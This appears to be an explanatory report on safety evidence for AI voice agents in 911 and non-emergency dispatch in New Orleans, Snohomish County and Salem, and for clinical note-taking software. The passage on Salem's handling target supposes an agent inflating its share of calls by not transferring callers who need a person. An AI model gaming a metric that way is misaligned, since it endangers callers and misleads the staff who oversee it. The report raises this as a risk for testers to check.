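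Lee and colleagues, who work mainly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, classify the kinds of claim, argument and evidence in AI safety cases and provide templates for combining them. Four patterns deal with recurring problems: abilities that developers discover late, the lack of a right answer, frequent updates, and decisions that depend on a threshold.

When there is no right answer to check against, the pattern is for a service to argue that the new system is no worse than what it replaces. This suits a non-emergency line, where the alternative to a voice agent is often a long wait. *Have a non-emergency?* (Norcross, 2026) reports that, according to an official in Salem, Oregon, callers had been left on hold for up to 25 minutes. But the comparison needs a reliable baseline, and few services know how often their own staff miss an emergency on that line.

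Lee and colleagues try their approach on software that evaluates tenders for a government, where a mistake is unlikely to kill anybody. They also propose a registry where public bodies could share checked safety cases. The registry might help dispatch centres more than the templates would, because many centres buy the same few products.

### Repeat crash reports in New Orleans

In August 2026 a Louisiana newspaper reported that New Orleans would use AI instead of people to answer 911 calls, and national outlets repeated the story. The newspaper later corrected it, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 centre, told Fox News that the real system is much narrower and isn't a large language model.

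The tool, made by Carbyne, has been in use since autumn 2023. OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) sets out its rules. The tool answers only when every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. The tool tells callers who say yes that responders know about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or know more. It can't end a call, send a vehicle or set a priority.

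All the AMLAS stages could apply to this tool. It has one task and, according to Fox News, OPCD trained it on local 911 recordings so that it could handle the city's accents and street names. When it can't understand a caller, the call goes to a person.

OPCD uses it because a single rush-hour crash can bring in hundreds of calls, leaving a call about a heart attack further back in the queue. The director, Karl Fasold, estimates that the agency is about 40 per cent short of full staffing and that the system saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day, according to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*.

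The main safety evidence is an audit. OPCD's spokesman said that staff had checked every call in the trial phase and that "100 percent were processed properly", but IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* notes that the agency didn't specify what "properly" meant. According to Fox News, staff reviewed all the calls the tool handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives, which Fox News takes to mean that the tool handled the calls it was meant to handle and no others. The agency that bought the tool was apparently judging it by the tool's own rules. Such an audit doesn't establish what happened to callers who said yes and hung up, such as a driver who hadn't noticed a second injured person.

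Three months is also a short time in which to detect a rare error. Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* reports that the tool handled about 3,500 events in 90 days. If the audit covered that many calls without finding an error, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,170, or about 12 errors a year. Carbyne's other figures also need to be treated with care, because the company expects the tool to deal with six of every 20 calls about a crash, while the OPCD figure in IBTimes UK is 15 to 18 of every 20.

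The most informative case came after the audit, in January 2025, when a man drove a truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street. Fasold told the *Times-Picayune*, in an article that Government Technology republished, that the AI answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person, and that the incident was classified as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. This is hard to reconcile with the published rules, since the first calls about an attack can't be repeat reports of it. An unrelated crash nearby may already have been on the system, or the tool may have worked differently at the time. OPCD's spokesman has said that for violent crimes the first voice "will always be a human being", which was not true of these two calls.

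The fallback worked, since both callers reached a person. But a circle with a 200-metre radius covers more than 12 hectares, which can hold thousands of people on a busy night, and a vehicle attack looks like a crash at first. A hazard analysis should include that case. A published account of those 20 seconds would be better evidence than the audit.

Outside critics have focused on other points. IBTimes UK quotes Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, as saying that getting it wrong just once would put a life at risk. Mistakes by human call-takers and calls stuck in a queue can also put lives at risk. Two Tulane computer scientists, Aron Culotta and Nick Mattei, know of no city policy on AI in emergency response and little national policy. Mattei thinks such tools can be useful for very well-contained jobs. Callers aren't explicitly told they are speaking to software, although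 the voice is obviously artificial.

### The non-emergency line in Snohomish County

Fasold is less cautious about the city's 311 information line, where OPCD plans to introduce a voice agent. If the agent fails, he told Axios, "it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". Experience in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, suggests that the distinction is less clear.

The county's dispatch centre, SNO911, has used a voice agent called Ava on its non-emergency line since late 2024. Callers explain their problem in their own words. Ava collects the details for staff to review, and transfers anyone who seems to have an emergency or asks for a person. The Seattle company Aurelian makes Ava. Aurelian's *MACC 911*, about an earlier customer in Grant County, credits "generative AI" but doesn't name the underlying model. The underlying model is therefore probably a language model, perhaps another company's,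 and the public can't tell which one or how often it changes.

SNO911 had strong reasons to act, because non-emergency calls had risen by 90 per cent in five years and the people who answer them also answer 911. According to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*, callers could wait 10 to 15 minutes, and Ava has since handled more than 220,000 calls.

Ava started work on the day of a severe storm. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* reports that the line took about 2,500 calls in the first 48 hours, and Ava transferred 149 of them as possible emergencies. One caller's husband, who had a health condition, was trapped in a chair lift between floors. The transfers show that Ava can recognise some emergencies. They also show that about 6 per cent of calls to a "non-emergency" line in a storm may be urgent, so an error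 could be tragic.

SNO911 hasn't published the most important number, which is how many emergencies Ava failed to transfer. Reviewers could estimate it with little work. If they listened to a random 300 of the calls that Ava kept during the storm and found no missed emergencies, they could be 95 per cent confident that it had missed fewer than about 24 across all the calls it kept.

Staff review many of Ava's calls, but not necessarily all. In Grant County's first two months, Ava took about 15,000 calls. About 7,000 created a request that staff reviewed, and 20 per cent of callers spoke to a person. Even if no call falls into both groups, that leaves about 5,000 that nobody at the dispatch centre heard or checked.

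SNO911 gave Aurelian 1,000 recent calls to help build the system, according to SNO911's *Aurelian Primer* (2024). A kind of emergency that occurs once in 1,000 calls has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from such a sample, but would have come up about 220 times since. The primer also presents Aurelian's ability to change the system in "near real-time" as an advantage. For a safety case, this is a hazard unless somebody reruns the tests after each change.

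Salem, which is also trying Ava, set a target for Ava to handle at least 40 per cent of calls, and after a month Ava was handling 60.7 per cent. This measure could reward the wrong behaviour, because an agent can raise the figure by not transferring callers who need a person.

No independent evaluation of Ava seems to exist. SNO911 is helping Aurelian try out Cora, which listens to real 911 calls and prompts the dispatcher. Ava's record isn't evidence that Cora works, because Cora has a different task, advising a busy dispatcher, and the Copenhagen alerts made little difference when they did that.

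### Note-taking software in hospitals

Note-taking software records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the note or letter. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft before anyone relies on it. Seattle's trial with ambulance crews follows the same pattern.

The usual argument for the software is that clinicians spend too much of their day writing. The best-known figure from the Cardiff trial, a 70 per cent cut in the time spent on clinic letters, fits that argument. It measures the benefit to staff but not whether the letters are correct.

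The main safeguard is the clinician's check, and it is weakest for omissions. A wrong dose is at least on the page, but a missing allergy leaves nothing to notice, and the clinician may be reading the draft several patients later. The time saving and the check also pull against each other, because the quickest way to finish a letter is to skim it. Suppose one draft in 50 contains an error that matters and clinicians catch nine in ten of these. One letter in 500 would then go out wrong, or 400 a year in a hospital that sends 200,000. (All these figures are invented, and letters that clinicians write themselves contain errors too.)

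Testers can assess a draft letter about a patient by listing the facts that any safe letter must contain, such as medicines, doses, allergies, the affected side of the body and what happens next, and counting how many the draft omits, alters or invents. They can't compare it with a single correct version, because two consultants would write different letters about the same patient. The list gives an open-ended system a target that testers can use in the AMLAS stages. They can also check letters written without the software against the same list, and repeat the test whenever the language model changes.

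They can also test how well clinicians check the drafts, by planting errors in drafts of simulated consultations and counting how many the clinicians miss. The result belongs in the hospital's safety case, because the vendor can't know how much time the hospital gives its doctors to read the drafts.
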